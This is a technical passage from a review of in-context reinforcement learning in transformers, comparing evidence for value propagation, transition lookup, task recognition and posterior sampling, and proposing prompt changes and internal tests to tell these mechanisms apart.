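Repeated mixing and the successor representation both combine a word with its neighbours, their neighbours and so on, although they weight the terms differently. Mixing could therefore make Llama's features resemble the successor representation without any TD learning. The comparison with one-step transition probabilities doesn't rule this out, because the successor representation also counts the current visit. Even a feature that only identified the current word would tend to match it better than it matched the transition table, in which no word follows itself. Mixing is a less obvious explanation for the large gap between the TD error (0.60) and the alternative signal (0.18), though that was only one of many possible alternatives.

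State values are the same kind of sum, with rewards in place of words. A model that retrieves what followed earlier visits to a state may pick up the next reward, and perhaps part of the return after it. Its activations would then contain the first terms of the sum, so a feature that resembles value could be a by-product of retrieval, just as the grid can be a by-product of copying words. Suppressing that feature might well make the model choose worse actions because it would damage the retrieved information.

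Both lines of research also found the expected structure alongside weaker performance. Llama-3.1-8B kept its map when its predictions had become poor, and Gemma and Qwen had TD-like features although they played the two-choice task less well. The presence of the structure therefore does not establish that a model relies on it to solve the task. The case for TD in Llama 3 70B is stronger than these observations suggest, because suppressing its TD-like features impaired its behaviour. But removing the map also impaired behaviour, which lookup can explain.

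*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports neurons that encode a different kind of TD error. The value here is the probability that the model will solve a problem, estimated after each paragraph of its reasoning by having it finish the solution several times. The error is the change in this value from one paragraph to the next. A model could track its chance of solving a problem without being able to carry rewards back through transitions in a prompt.

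### Do newer models use the rewards at all?

Value propagation requires a model to treat rewards as information about which actions are good. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including Qwen-3.5-9B, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The models were shown their earlier attempts at a task and the reward for each. In two of the three benchmarks, they had to write a short program, and the reward was the share of tests it passed. The third, ScienceWorld, is a text game in which an agent carries out simple science tasks over many steps.

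Qwen-3.5-9B improved over repeated attempts on all three benchmarks. It improved almost as much when Kwon and colleagues made the rewards random, removed them, or reversed them so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst. In a second experiment, all six models received the same five attempts at each programming problem with different reward labels. Performance improved over having no attempts to read in 147 of the 360 combinations of model and problem. The true rewards worked better than both the random and the reversed ones in only 14 of those 147.

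The models mostly imitated the attempts in their prompts. When Qwen-3.5-9B's prompt contained no earlier attempts, 16.3% of its programs matched one of ten stored attempts by chance. This rose to 34.3% when the prompt included those attempts without rewards. Adding the true rewards shifted its choices slightly toward better attempts. The model reproduced the best attempt in 3.0% of its answers instead of 1.8%, and the worst in 2.5% instead of 3.1%. Placing the best attempt last in the prompt had a much larger effect, raising its share to 13.2%. Instructing the model not to repeat earlier attempts changed almost nothing.

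This favours retrieving actions over any method that estimates value, at least for these tasks. It doesn't contradict the finding that rewards affect Llama's choices in the two-choice task, because a language model has a strong prior about what a good program looks like but none about whether left or right leads to more points. Writing a program is also a single action here, so there is no later state to propagate value from.

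ScienceWorld is the closer comparison, because its episodes have many steps. Qwen-3.5-9B averaged −42.2 with its own earlier episodes in its prompt, and −38.6 when Kwon and colleagues shuffled the middle steps of those episodes. Shuffling breaks the chain from one step to the next, so a model that propagated value along the chain should have done worse. However, the model scored −43.0 with records from a different task, so the unshuffled episodes were barely more useful than irrelevant ones, and shuffling them had little benefit to remove. The model was also small, and a larger one might use links between steps that Qwen-3.5-9B did not. Llama's 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance even when the reward was only two steps away.

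## How training data and training targets shape the strategy

The transformers examined so far use different strategies. Networks trained to predict values learned TD updates, a network trained to output the best move computed directions and marked paths, and language models often imitated whatever was in their prompts. These networks differed at least as much in their training as in their architecture. Training matters even more for task recognition, where the model uses the context only to identify the task and draws the answer from its weights.

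### Acting as if a sampled task were the true one

Posterior sampling formalizes this idea. At the start of each episode, the agent samples a task from its updated beliefs and follows that task's optimal policy until the episode ends. Early samples vary a lot, which makes the agent explore, and later samples settle on the true task. In bandits, this method is called Thompson sampling.

Lee and colleagues argue that training on optimal actions is enough for their Decision-Pretrained Transformer to learn posterior sampling. A network that fits its training examples perfectly must output the probability that each action is optimal, given the transitions in its context. For a single decision, sampling an action from these probabilities is posterior sampling.

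Longer episodes need an extra step, because the agent has to stick with the task it drew. Suppose it stands in the middle of a corridor and the goal is equally likely to be five steps to the left or five to the right. An agent that redraws the task at every step wanders at random and needs 25 steps on average to reach either end, whereas an agent that commits needs 5. Lee and colleagues' theorem therefore gives the network an additional input, the states and actions of the current episode, and trains it to treat those actions as optimal. One step right then rules out the task with the goal on the left. The probability of a whole sequence of actions becomes

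P(a₁, …, a_H | D) = Σ P(task | D) · Πₕ P(aₕ is optimal in sₕ for that task)

which is what posterior sampling produces. Their multi-step experiments left out the extra input, so the theorem covers them only approximately.

The theorem also assumes that the network fits its training distribution exactly, and that whoever collected the transitions had no private knowledge of the task. If an expert collected them, the choice of actions is itself evidence about which ones are good. Lee and colleagues trained a second bandit network, with the same architecture and training target, on contexts that included varying amounts of expert data. It behaved like an algorithm that prefers well-tried actions, while the original network continued to resemble Thompson sampling. So a network can learn to favour the actions it sees most often because those were more likely to be the best in its training data.

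Posterior sampling describes a network's outputs but not how it computes them. If there are few training tasks, the weights can store an optimal policy for each. Lee and colleagues tested a network in a dark room with 100 cells. Given random contexts with an average return of 1.1, it earned 61.5 on goals it had not trained on. It can't have stored those exact tasks, but interpolating between neighbouring goals is easy in an open room. If the tasks had arbitrary layouts, the network would have to work out the optimal action largely from the transitions. It might do so by propagating value, and its outputs could still match posterior sampling.

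A transformer's weights can also hold some of the information it needs to choose an action. Lee and colleagues trained a network on bandit tasks in which each action's reward depended on fixed hidden features of the action and on a parameter that changed from task to task. The contexts came from an algorithm that did not use this structure. The network still did almost as well as an algorithm that was given the features, so it must have learned something equivalent to them in training and used the context to estimate the parameter.

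### Do trained networks pass the test?

The October 2026 study *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* uses bandits to check two properties that an exact posterior sampler must have.

The tests of the first property change the context without changing the relevant evidence. When rewards have Gaussian noise of known size, the only relevant evidence about an action is how many times the agent tried it and the total reward from those tries. Two changes preserve both numbers: sorting the records by reward, and replacing each action's rewards with values scattered around their average that add up to the same total. Neither should affect a posterior sampler's choices, but both affected the Decision-Pretrained Transformer's. It failed all 56 tests, which covered three kinds of bandit and contexts of 25 to 500 records, with p-values of at most 0.0002.

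The other property is that an agent shouldn't be able to predict how its beliefs will shift. If it samples future actions and rewards from its current beliefs, its action probabilities after seeing them should, on average, equal its present ones. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer can't predict rewards, so the researchers trained two variants that predict both actions and rewards. One variant failed every test, and the other passed only two.

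The second variant's failures are more informative because its training target avoids a problem with the first variant's. The first variant learns to predict the reward of the best action, which tends to be higher than the reward of an action the agent happened to try. For example, if two coins have success rates that are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a given coin succeeds half the time on average, but the better of the two succeeds two-thirds of the time. The first variant then treats these inflated rewards as ordinary evidence, so even an exactly Bayesian version could fail. The second variant instead predicts the next action and reward in a recorded sequence.

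These results are evidence against exact posterior sampling, but weaker evidence against approximate versions. With 5,000 samples per test, even a small systematic deviation gives a tiny p-value. Records sorted by reward are also extremely rare in training, so training did little to make the network handle them correctly. Sensitivity to order doesn't fully explain the failures, because a version of the network designed to ignore order passed the sorting tests but still failed when the researchers replaced the rewards.

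In Gaussian bandits, the second variant failed the tests, but its regret was close to Thompson sampling's. Matching a posterior sampler's performance is therefore weak evidence that a model does posterior sampling. Bandit experiments can't test value propagation.

### Recognition and lookup as separate circuits

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) gives the clearest account of how recognition works inside a transformer. The network in this study predicts the next state in a sequence, with no actions or rewards, so the study does not concern value estimation. It is still a useful comparison because the network can make its prediction either by looking up what followed the current state earlier in the sequence or by recognising a familiar source.

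The sequences came from K Markov chains, each a 10 × 10 table of transition probabilities, which the researchers drew at random before training and kept fixed. A two-layer transformer could predict the next state well in two ways. It could count which states followed earlier visits to the current state, which works for any chain, or it could identify which of the K chains produced the sequence and use that chain's table, stored in its weights. Identifying the chain needs less context, because an average state appears only about 26 times in 256 steps. That gives a rough estimate of ten probabilities, while picking one chain out of 94 takes fewer than seven bits of information.

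Gibson and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each method. The counting circuit is an induction head that averages over all the earlier matches. The other circuit, which they call a task recognition head, encodes every pair of neighbouring states as a vector λ and averages these vectors over the sequence:

φ = (1/n) Σ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)

A later layer combines φ with the current state to produce the prediction. To check that φ identifies the chain, the researchers took φ from a sequence generated by chain B and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from chain A. The network then predicted according to chain B's table.

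The number of training chains largely determined which circuit the network used:

| Number of training chains | What the network learned |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | To recognise the chain |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To count transitions, then gradually to recognise the chain |
| Above about 7,000 | To count transitions, with no sign that it would switch |

The lower threshold depends on which circuit forms first. Slowing the induction head's growth doubled it, and speeding up memorisation by giving the network the chain's identity raised it tenfold. The upper threshold seems to reflect how many tables the weights can store and retrieve. Its value is extrapolated from how much longer networks took to start memorising as K grew, though a separate estimate from the share of chains they memorised gave a similar figure of about 5,000.

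In the middle range, a network's mechanism can change during training, so researchers who examine it at different points could correctly report different mechanisms. A task vector doesn't prove memorisation. With enough training chains and a wide enough φ, a simplified recognition circuit learned to read transition frequencies from the vector and predicted unfamiliar chains well without an induction head.

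Variety has a similar effect in other problems. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the shift from memorising to generalising in linear regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a related shift, using a measure of diversity other than the number of tasks. Transformers trained with too little diversity learned in context only on tasks from the training distribution, while those trained with more could handle the entire space of linear functions.

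### Learning an environment's transitions

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes environment recognition from environment learning in world models, which predict the next observation after an action. Recognition mixes the predictions of environment models stored in the weights, according to how well each fits the context. Learning uses only the context to estimate what usually follows a given state and action.

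They derive upper bounds on the error of each method. The bound for recognition grows with the number of training environments and, in an unfamiliar environment, includes an error that no amount of context removes, because even the best stored match is wrong. The bound for learning depends on the environment's complexity and shrinks with the length T of the context:

error ≤ √( 2·O·S·A·log(4O/δ) / T )

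O, S and A are the numbers of observations, states and actions, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. Training on many simple environments should therefore favour learning, while training on a few complicated ones should favour recognition. Wang, Chen and colleagues also predict that very long training pushes a model back towards recognition as its stored models improve, much as Gibson and colleagues saw in Markov chains. They report that experiments with randomised cart-poles and generated mazes agree with the theory.

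Comparing upper bounds only loosely predicts which method training will find. With nine states, four actions and δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only to contexts longer than about 41,000 steps, far longer than those in most of the experiments described so far. The predicted direction is more credible than the numbers. It fits the earlier result that TD weights did not emerge when all tasks shared the same features or the same dynamics.

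Environment learning, in this sense, is still a form of lookup, because it predicts outcomes by retrieving what followed similar states and actions. A network would have to chain these predictions to estimate the value of a distant reward. Training on a wide variety of tasks favors networks that use the transitions in their context, but not necessarily networks that propagate value through them.

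### What each training target rewards

The training target can provide that reason. Take the first episode of the two-episode prompt, where the agent went right from s1 and then down from s2 to the dead end. Each kind of target labels these two steps differently:

| Training target | Label for the step from s1 | Label for the step from s2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded action | right | down |
| Optimal action | right | up |
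| Observed return | 0 | 0 |
| Bellman target with the best next action | 0.9 | 0 |

A network trained to predict recorded actions does well by copying what the agent did in similar states, including its mistakes. If the targets are optimal actions, copying works poorly unless an expert produced the context, but the network can still predict them by recognising the maze. The Bellman target for s1 is γ times the network's own estimate of the value of the best action at s2, so it reaches 0.9 only after the network has learned that going up from s2 is worth 1. Training on this target directly rewards the network for making its value estimates at successive states consistent, as value propagation does.

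But the training program computes the backup, so the network can still learn the right answer at s1 without computing anything about s2 when it reads a new prompt.

### Q-targets compared with imitation

Lin and colleagues tested how much the training target matters by training matched transformers on the same recorded data, some to predict the recorded actions and others to learn from Bellman targets. In the Bellman targets, the context for estimating the next state's value also includes the transition the agent has just made. Strictly speaking, the network therefore learns the value of acting while continuing to learn, so an action can earn credit for the information it brings.

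Their main bandit task had ten actions and lasted 200 steps. The figures are the total shortfall from the best action, averaged over five training runs, so lower is better:

| Training data | Q-targets | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 32.0 | 220.9 |
| Half random, half expert | 36.2 | 140.0 |
| Expert actions | 38.1 | 46.3 |

The imitating network was only as good as the behaviour it copied. The Q-target network did slightly better with random data, probably because random behaviour tries every action. This is strong evidence that the target can move a network away from copying, but not evidence of propagation, since this is a bandit task. Depth still helped. In one set of runs, the shortfall fell from 122.3 with one layer to 33.6 with two, and barely changed with more layers.

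The dark room is more relevant because its rewards are delayed. Lin and colleagues compared the full method with a version trained on observed returns and another that couldn't see the context:

| Version | Reward, random training data | Reward, expert training data |
|---|---|---|
| Bellman targets | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| Observed returns | 9.3 | 13.8 |
| Bellman targets, no context | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The context is clearly essential, but it would be under retrieval, recognition or propagation alike. The advantage of Bellman targets over observed returns is harder to interpret. A network trained on returns learns the value of the recorded behaviour, while one trained on Bellman targets learns the value of better behaviour, so the second should choose better actions even if both use their contexts in the same way. The difference may also be partly due to chance. Lin and colleagues measured uncertainty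 across test episodes, not across training runs. In a separate dark-room experiment with random data, five runs of the Q-target method averaged 8.3 with a standard deviation of 8.8, which is larger than the gap between the two targets.

Training on Bellman targets did not always give better results. In Key-to-Door with expert data, the network trained on Q-targets did worse than the one trained by imitation. Rewards are very rare in that task, so the Bellman backups had little reward information to propagate during training.

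### Values for actions the context never tried

A network that outputs Q-values must assign a value to every action, including those missing from its context. Lin and colleagues tested this with bandit contexts in which the agent had used only seven of the ten actions. The network received the features of all ten, and rewards depended on those features in the same way for tried and untried actions, so it had some basis for estimating the values of the other three.

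On average, the network did not overrate the untried actions relative to the tried ones. Its mistakes came from choosing the highest estimate. If three estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the largest error is about 0.85σ on average. The errors are probably bigger for actions without direct evidence, so one of these actions can easily get the highest estimate without being the best. In 20.6% of tasks, the network picked an untried action that was worse than the best tried one.

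This result came from a version that averages the next action values with a softmax and calculates them with a slowly updated copy of the network. A simpler version with a hard maximum made the mistake in 25.9% of tasks. Lin and colleagues then added a standard penalty that lowers the values of actions missing from the data, but found no reliable improvement. The penalty doesn't distinguish between untried actions that are overrated and those that are best.

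In a task with several steps, backups would spread such errors. Suppose s2 in the two-episode prompt had an untried third action, and the network wrongly valued it at 1.3. The best-action backup for (s1, right) would then be 1.17 instead of 0.9. A network that only copied recorded actions would avoid this mistake, but it would also miss an untried action that was better than all the others. An untried action has no recorded outcome to look up or to chain with other transitions, so the network has to estimate its value from similar actions or from what its weights learned in training.

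### Value training on top of task recognition

In *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) combine Bellman training with an explicit mechanism for recognising tasks. They first train a world model to predict rewards and next states. Part of this model compresses recent transitions into vectors that describe the task, and these vectors replace the raw transitions in the transformer's prompt. The transformer outputs a policy, a state value V and a state-action value Q.

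The Q output learns from the target r + γV(s′). To make V reflect good actions rather than average ones, Liu and colleagues train it with a lopsided squared error:

loss = ω(Q − V)² if Q is above V, and (1 − ω)(Q − V)² otherwise

With ω above 0.5, the loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. In the two-episode prompt, the recorded actions at s2 are worth 0 and 1 and occur equally often, so the loss is smallest at V(s2) = ω. At ω = 0.9, Q(s1, right) would be 0.81, compared with 0.45 if V(s2) were the average value of those actions and 0.9 if it were the best. The method never has to estimate the value of an action that is missing from the training data. The policy output still imitates recorded actions, but gives exponentially more weight to those with a high Q relative to V.

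On unseen dark-room goals, the method earned 66.1, compared with 42.7 for Algorithm Distillation and 22.1 for the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, after training on suboptimal data. Liu and colleagues also removed the main components in turn. In one of their tasks a simulated robot has to run at an unknown speed, and in another it has to run in an unknown direction:

| Version | Return, unknown speed | Return, unknown direction |
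|---|---|---|
| Full method | −35.5 | 813 |
| No value training | −63.7 | 784 |
| No task vectors | −56.2 | 694 |
| Neither | −78.4 | 591 |

Value training mattered more when the speed was unknown, and the task vectors mattered more when the direction was unknown. When Liu and colleagues plotted the task vectors, those for different speeds lay along a line and those for different directions formed a ring. The prompt therefore roughly identifies the speed or direction needed, and the transformer's weights can supply the matching values and actions. The system could propagate values entirely during training and only recognise the task when it reads a new context.

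Liu and colleagues' test of stitching has the same ambiguity. After training on suboptimal episodes, the full method earned more reward than the best recorded episode, while the versions without value training never did. But the test used the training tasks, so it is good evidence that Q-learning combined pieces of different episodes while updating the weights. It doesn't show whether the transformer can combine pieces of episodes that it sees only in its context.

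### Better scores from the same mechanism

Value training also helped in a much broader comparison. In *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL*, Tarasov, Nikulin and colleagues (2025) kept the transformer from Algorithm Distillation but trained it with three Q-learning objectives instead of training it to imitate recorded actions. Across their dark-room and Key-to-Door datasets, performance on unseen goals improved by 16.6% with ordinary deep Q-learning, 23.7% with a method that avoids untried actions and 28.8% with one that penalizes the values of untried actions. The penalty was more useful here than in Lin and colleagues' bandits, perhaps because overestimates can build up over several steps. Imitation was slightly better on a few of the smaller dark-room datasets, which had only 20 or 40 training goals and one learning history for each.

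Tarasov and colleagues did not examine how their networks used the context, and we can't infer this from the scores. If two networks recognised mazes in the same way, one trained on recorded actions would associate each maze with whatever the agent usually did there, while one trained on Q-targets would associate it with the best move. The second would score much higher, although the two would differ only in the answers stored in their weights.

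A network can also learn to perform backups from a training target that doesn't involve them, as the 30-layer TD networks did when trained on Monte Carlo returns.

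## Tests that tell the hypotheses apart

An experimenter can test how a network uses a prompt by changing the prompt in a way that should alter the answer under one hypothesis but not another, or by intervening on the network's activations. These tests are more informative than the network's score or training target, which don't show how it uses the prompt. Both tests need care because different procedures often respond to a change in the same way.

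### When a matching number misleads

On the two-episode prompt, TD gives (s1, right) a value of 0.45. Two shortcuts produce the same number. One averages the returns after (s1, right) and (s3, right), and the other averages the last reward of every episode and discounts the result once.

Now add a third episode that starts at s2 and goes up to the goal for a reward of 1. Two of the three visits to s2 end at the goal, so TD values s2 at 2/3 and (s1, right) at 0.6. The average return stays at 0.45, because the prompt contains no new step from s1 or s3. The discounted average of the last rewards also rises to 0.6. Separating it from TD takes a fourth episode, in which one step from an unrelated state s4 earns 1 at a different exit:

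| Procedure | Two episodes | Third added | Fourth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the returns after (s1, right) and (s3, right) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Average the last rewards and discount once | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.675 |
| TD | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Q-learning with a softened maximum | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Q-learning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The Q-learning values don't change, because another record of going up from s2 doesn't affect what going up is worth. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* uses the softened version, with a temperature of 1.

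A trained network will rarely match these values exactly. The linear TD network from the earlier example, stopped after two layers, would raise its estimate only from 0.225 to 0.288 after the third episode. The direction of the change is therefore a better test than the value. The test is also clearer if s4 is as similar to s1 as s2 is. A network that only averages over similar states should then change its estimate about equally after the third and fourth episodes, whereas TD should change its estimate mainly after the third.

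Behaviour over many trials can also mislead. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) tested a recurrent agent on the two-step task, which psychologists use to detect planning. Each first choice usually leads to one second-stage state and occasionally to the other. If a rare transition ends in a reward, a planner should switch its first choice, because the other choice usually leads to the rewarded state. A learner that simply reinforces rewarded actions repeats its first choice. The agent's choices matched the planner's pattern, although its training method involved no planning.

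A short rule without lookahead gives the same pattern. It repeats the first choice after a rewarded common transition or an unrewarded rare one, and otherwise switches. A network trained on many versions of the task could learn that rule. Fang and Rajan looked inside their own network, found no such planning, and contrast this result with the earlier interpretation.

### Six changes to try

**Splitting the route.** In a stitching test, no single trajectory in the prompt should run all the way from the query state to the reward. If the prompt contains only isolated transitions, like those He and colleagues used, the model also has no returns to copy. The experimenter should ask for the value, or for a first move that competes with a tempting alternative, because a model may be able to complete the route by looking up one step at a time.

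One test adds a decoy state that looks much like s1, but going right from it ends the episode with a reward of −1. If s1 gives 0.4 of its attention to the decoy's record and the rest to its own, return lookup on the two-episode prompt gives −0.4. The softmax version of TD in *Beyond Linear Attention* also gives −0.4 after one layer. If the decoy attends to s1's record in the same proportion and s2 attends only to its own records, the estimate for s1 then rises to −0.05 after two layers, 0.05 after three and 0.37 after ten, converging to 0.45. A shallow network that propagates value can therefore make the same error as return lookup, so the test is much more informative at several depths.

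**Changing a distant reward.** Raising the reward in the third episode, which starts at s2, from 1 to 2 moves the TD estimate for (s3, right) from 0.6 to 0.9 and the Q-learning estimate from 0.9 to 1.35, while the average return stays at 0.45. This is a better test than doubling the reward at the end of episode 2, which also doubles the return recorded for (s3, right) and so raises both the average return and the TD estimate to 0.9.

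If the model outputs only actions, the prompt needs an alternative whose value lies between the old and new estimates. If going left from s1 ends the episode with a return of 0.7, TD switches from left to right when the reward changes. Q-learning makes the same switch if going left is worth 1.1. Return lookup chooses left before and after the change in both cases.

**Deleting a link.** This test adds a state m between s2 and the goal in the two-episode prompt, so that the step from s2 up to m earns no reward. TD then gives (s1, right) a value of 0.405 and Q-learning gives 0.81. Deleting the step from s2 to m leaves the reward in the prompt but reduces both values to 0. Lookup's answer doesn't change if the prompt states the returns. Deleting another unrewarded step that isn't on the route serves as a control.

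**Varying layers and distance.** A TD network with L layers, like those of Wang and colleagues, can detect a reward at most L steps away, so with three layers a reward on the fourth step should have no effect. A three-layer network that doubles its reach with each layer would detect that reward but not one on the fifth step. The experimenter needs to train networks of several depths on chains with a single reward, and plot their outputs against the distance to the reward.

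The relevant evidence is an edge that moves outwards as the networks get deeper. General improvement isn't enough, because extra layers can also help a network distinguish similar states. The usual measure, which Wang and colleagues used in their later work too, averages the error over all states and would blur such an edge. All the distances tested should also occur in training, since a network can fail on unfamiliar distances for other reasons.

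To **rewire the environment**, the experimenter keeps the state vectors, actions and rewards but changes which states lead to which. A model that identifies an environment by its state vectors should give the same answer as before. If the experimenter instead replaces the vectors and keeps the transitions, the propagated value should not change.

The table lists each hypothesis's prediction for Q(s1, right), or for the chosen move if the hypothesis is about moves. The first and third rows use the three-episode prompt, and the deletion row uses the two-episode prompt with m added.

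| Change | Lookup of similar transitions | Value propagation | Task recognition | Positions on a map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the route between episodes | 0, or 0.45 if s1 and s3 look alike | 0.6 for TD, 0.9 for Q-learning | Right only for familiar layouts | Finds the goal, perhaps by an unrecorded shortcut |
| Add a decoy | Moves towards the decoy's outcome | Moves at first, then recovers with depth | Little change | No change once the positions are clear |
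| Raise the third episode's reward to 2 | No change | 0.6 to 0.9, or 0.9 to 1.35 | Changes only if such rewards varied in training | Same direction |
| Delete the step from s2 to m | No change | Falls to 0 | Little change | No change if other steps locate the goal |
| Move the reward further away | Rewards: 0 beyond one step. Returns: no limit within an episode | 0 beyond L steps, or beyond 2ᴸ⁻¹ with doubling | No limit tied to depth | Limit depends on building the map |
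| Rewire the links but keep the appearance | No change if the outcomes recorded at s1 stay the same | Follows the new links | Old answer | Wrong if the new links break the geometry |

Identifying a mechanism requires several rows. A network that marks the path to the reward, as the maze model seems to do, should respond to the deleted link but not to the size of the reward. A network that propagates values should respond to both.

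### Reward revaluation

Psychologists have long changed distant rewards to find out what people and animals have learned. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a design with two versions. Participants first learn two routes that end in different rewards. The experimenter then starts them partway along each route. In one version they discover that the rewards have changed, and in the other that the middle states now lead to the opposite ends. Finally, they choose between the two starting points, which they haven't revisited.

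A learner that stores only the value of each starting point keeps its old preference in both versions, while one that simulates the routes afresh changes its preference in both. The successor representation stores expected visits, not rewards, so it should adjust to new rewards but not to new links. *Probabilistic Successor Representations with Kalman Temporal Differences* (2019) models an experiment in which people partly adjusted to both changes, but handled changed rewards better than changed links. Running both tests would be a useful check on the features in Llama that resemble a successor representation.

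The psychological categories need adjusting for transformers, because passing these tests doesn't distinguish a network that simulates routes from one that performs TD across its layers. TD normally fails the tests because it updates each state once, when the learner visits it, and the learner never returns to the start. But a transformer that performs TD across its layers processes the whole prompt again at every layer, so it can revise the value of the starting point without a new visit.

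*Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turned these experiments into short stories for language models. In one, room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds $10, and room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds $50. After the reward change, room 5 holds $100. After the link change, room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Either change alone makes room 1 the right choice from the lobby, but a model that looks up the original returns would still choose room 2.

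However, the second story is a poor test of TD as the transformers described earlier would perform it, because they average all the records in the prompt rather than treating the latest one as a correction. After the reward change, room 5 is worth an average of $55 and room 6 is worth $50, so room 1 comes out only slightly ahead. After the link change, rooms 3 and 4 have each led once to $10 and once to $50, so both routes are worth $30 and the choice between them is arbitrary. Replacing the old record, or repeating the new one several times, would give a clear result.

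GPT-4 scored 0.67 on the reward changes and 0.60 on the link changes, averaged over several environments and settings. It scored 0.58 on finding the most rewarding route before any change. A model that only looked up old returns should have done much worse after a change than before it. But guessing between two rooms would score 0.5, so these scores are weak evidence that GPT-4 did more than look up old returns.

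Momennejad and colleagues suggest that the models did better in small environments because the prompt already described whole paths, and the models only had to change one step. GPT-4's score fell from 0.99 on one-step routes to 0.82 on two-step routes and 0.55 on three-step routes. A limit on how far information travels would produce this decline, but so would many other difficulties with longer routes. The models tested are also far weaker than current ones.

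### Which tests researchers have run

Stitching has been studied most thoroughly. Fang and Rajan sorted the query states in their mazes by when the agent had visited them. For states it visited before finding a reward, tabular Q-learning did about as well as the transformer. For states it visited only after the last reward, Q-learning did worse than the transformer, because the recorded steps led away from the reward and Q-learning couldn't propagate value back along them. Fang and Rajan think the transformer had learned to infer the reverse of a recorded move. Neither lookup nor propagating value along recorded steps would explain that. However, heading back towards the root is usually right in these mazes, so a default tendency to do so could explain part of the transformer's advantage.

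Tests of changed rewards have been less precise. Kwon and colleagues altered the rewards for whole attempts, not a single distant reward. Their result held even with instructions to explore, exploit or reason about rewards. When Demircan and colleagues changed the rewards in the two-choice task, Llama kept playing complete episodes, so it could have learned the new returns directly.

The closest results on depth and distance come from Ritter and colleagues' agent and the maze transformer. In the agent, a distance map spread outwards with each round of attention. The maze transformer showed a similar pattern, with probes for the path tags becoming accurate first for the records nearest the goal and furthest from it, and later for those in between. Wang and colleagues trained TD networks with one to four layers, but every state had its own reward, so there was no single distance to vary.

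Environment swaps have mostly been done in the reverse form, as in Fang and Rajan's tests with new state vectors. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports a test on a transformer whose map seems to be in its weights. On 75% of steps, the test imposed the least likely legal move from which the goal was still reachable in time. Over 10,000 rides, the transformer stopped at the goal in 63.6% and made an illegal move in 25.6%. This measures how well a model with a stored map handles unfamiliar routes, not whether a model can read new links from its prompt.

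No published study seems to have applied reward revaluation, a deliberate decoy, the deletion of a single link or a rewired environment to a transformer trained for in-context reinforcement learning. None seems to have varied layers and distance together in such a network either.

### Making every close neighbour wrong

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, March 2026) describes a task in which all the closest examples are misleading, whereas a decoy makes only one similar record misleading. A two-layer transformer learned to predict rows of cells that are either 0 or 1. Each cell's next value is the XOR of its current value and those of its two neighbours, which is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1. Gray excluded one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from the training loss wherever it occurred.

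Flipping any one cell changes the outcome, so the three patterns closest to the missing one all have the opposite outcome. Gray proves that nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors can't predict the missing pattern's outcome correctly. The transformer could still infer it, because a wrong value at one time step causes errors in later predictions that do count in training. It succeeded in 8 of 80 runs with short training, and in 47 of 60 longer runs on patterns it had initially got wrong.

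In a second task, the transformer received five numbers. The first four showed the result of two operations, such as XOR followed by OR, and the transformer had to identify the operations and apply the second one to the fifth number. Seven operations make 49 ordered pairs, and Gray held out one pair at a time. Nearest neighbours scored 0% on every held-out pair. The transformer scored 41.8% on average, and its best result was 73.2% on XOR followed by OR.

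Gray's proof doesn't cover this second task. If the nearest-neighbour method copies whole answers from training examples, it can't output a pair it has never seen, so its 0% score may be weaker evidence than it seems. Another baseline worked out a table for each operation from the training data, then tried every pair of tables. It scored at least 99.2% on the seven pairs that Gray reports in detail. A program that combines several lookups therefore nearly solves this task, though a single lookup fails, and the same distinction separates value propagation from retrieval.

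Gray also checked which inputs the transformer used. When Gray changed the third and fourth numbers to fit a different second operation, the transformer predicted the new operation 77% to 100% of the time. Changing the first two numbers left its answer for the second operation unchanged 94% to 100% of the time. Replacing the fifth number, which carries no information about the operations, changed at most 3% of the operations it predicted. These checks are better evidence than accuracy alone because they test predictions about which part of the answer should change and which should stay the same.

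The study tests whether a transformer can learn a rule during training, not whether one with fixed weights can infer values from its context, but the design would transfer easily. The adapted test would give eight states three-bit codes and use one state as the query. Each of the other seven would end the episode in one step, with a reward of 1 if its code differs from the query's in two bits and 0 if it differs in one or three. One record would show an unrewarded step from the query state to a state m, and another would show a reward of 1 from m.

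Three of the seven neighbours earn 1, but the three closest earn 0. If m resembles none of the coded states, any average whose weights don't increase with distance is at most 0.5, while value propagation gives 0.9. Half of the prompts should reverse the rewards, so the network can't succeed by always giving a high answer.

### What each internal method can establish

Internal methods can find a mechanism that behaviour doesn't reveal, but each has typical errors. A probe can show that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. It may also pick up something correlated with the target, as happened with distance and value in the gridworlds, or miss a quantity that the network represents in an unexpected form.

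Comparing layers makes a probe more informative. In Gray's network, a linear probe predicted the XOR with 51.6% accuracy from the input embedding, 56.8% after the first layer and 98.4% after the second. The same kind of probe couldn't read the answer from the input, so the network must have computed it. Nearest neighbours also sometimes reached 100% on the final activations, although they scored 0% on the raw patterns. Lookup can therefore appear to explain a network's answers if the experimenter measures similarity after the network has computed them. An experimenter could make the same mistake with values if earlier layers have already placed states of equal value close together.

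Attention maps show how strongly a layer draws on each record, but not what information the record contains at that layer. As a result, temporal-difference (TD) learning can look like repeated lookup. Gray treats attention maps as descriptive and relies on interventions for causal evidence.

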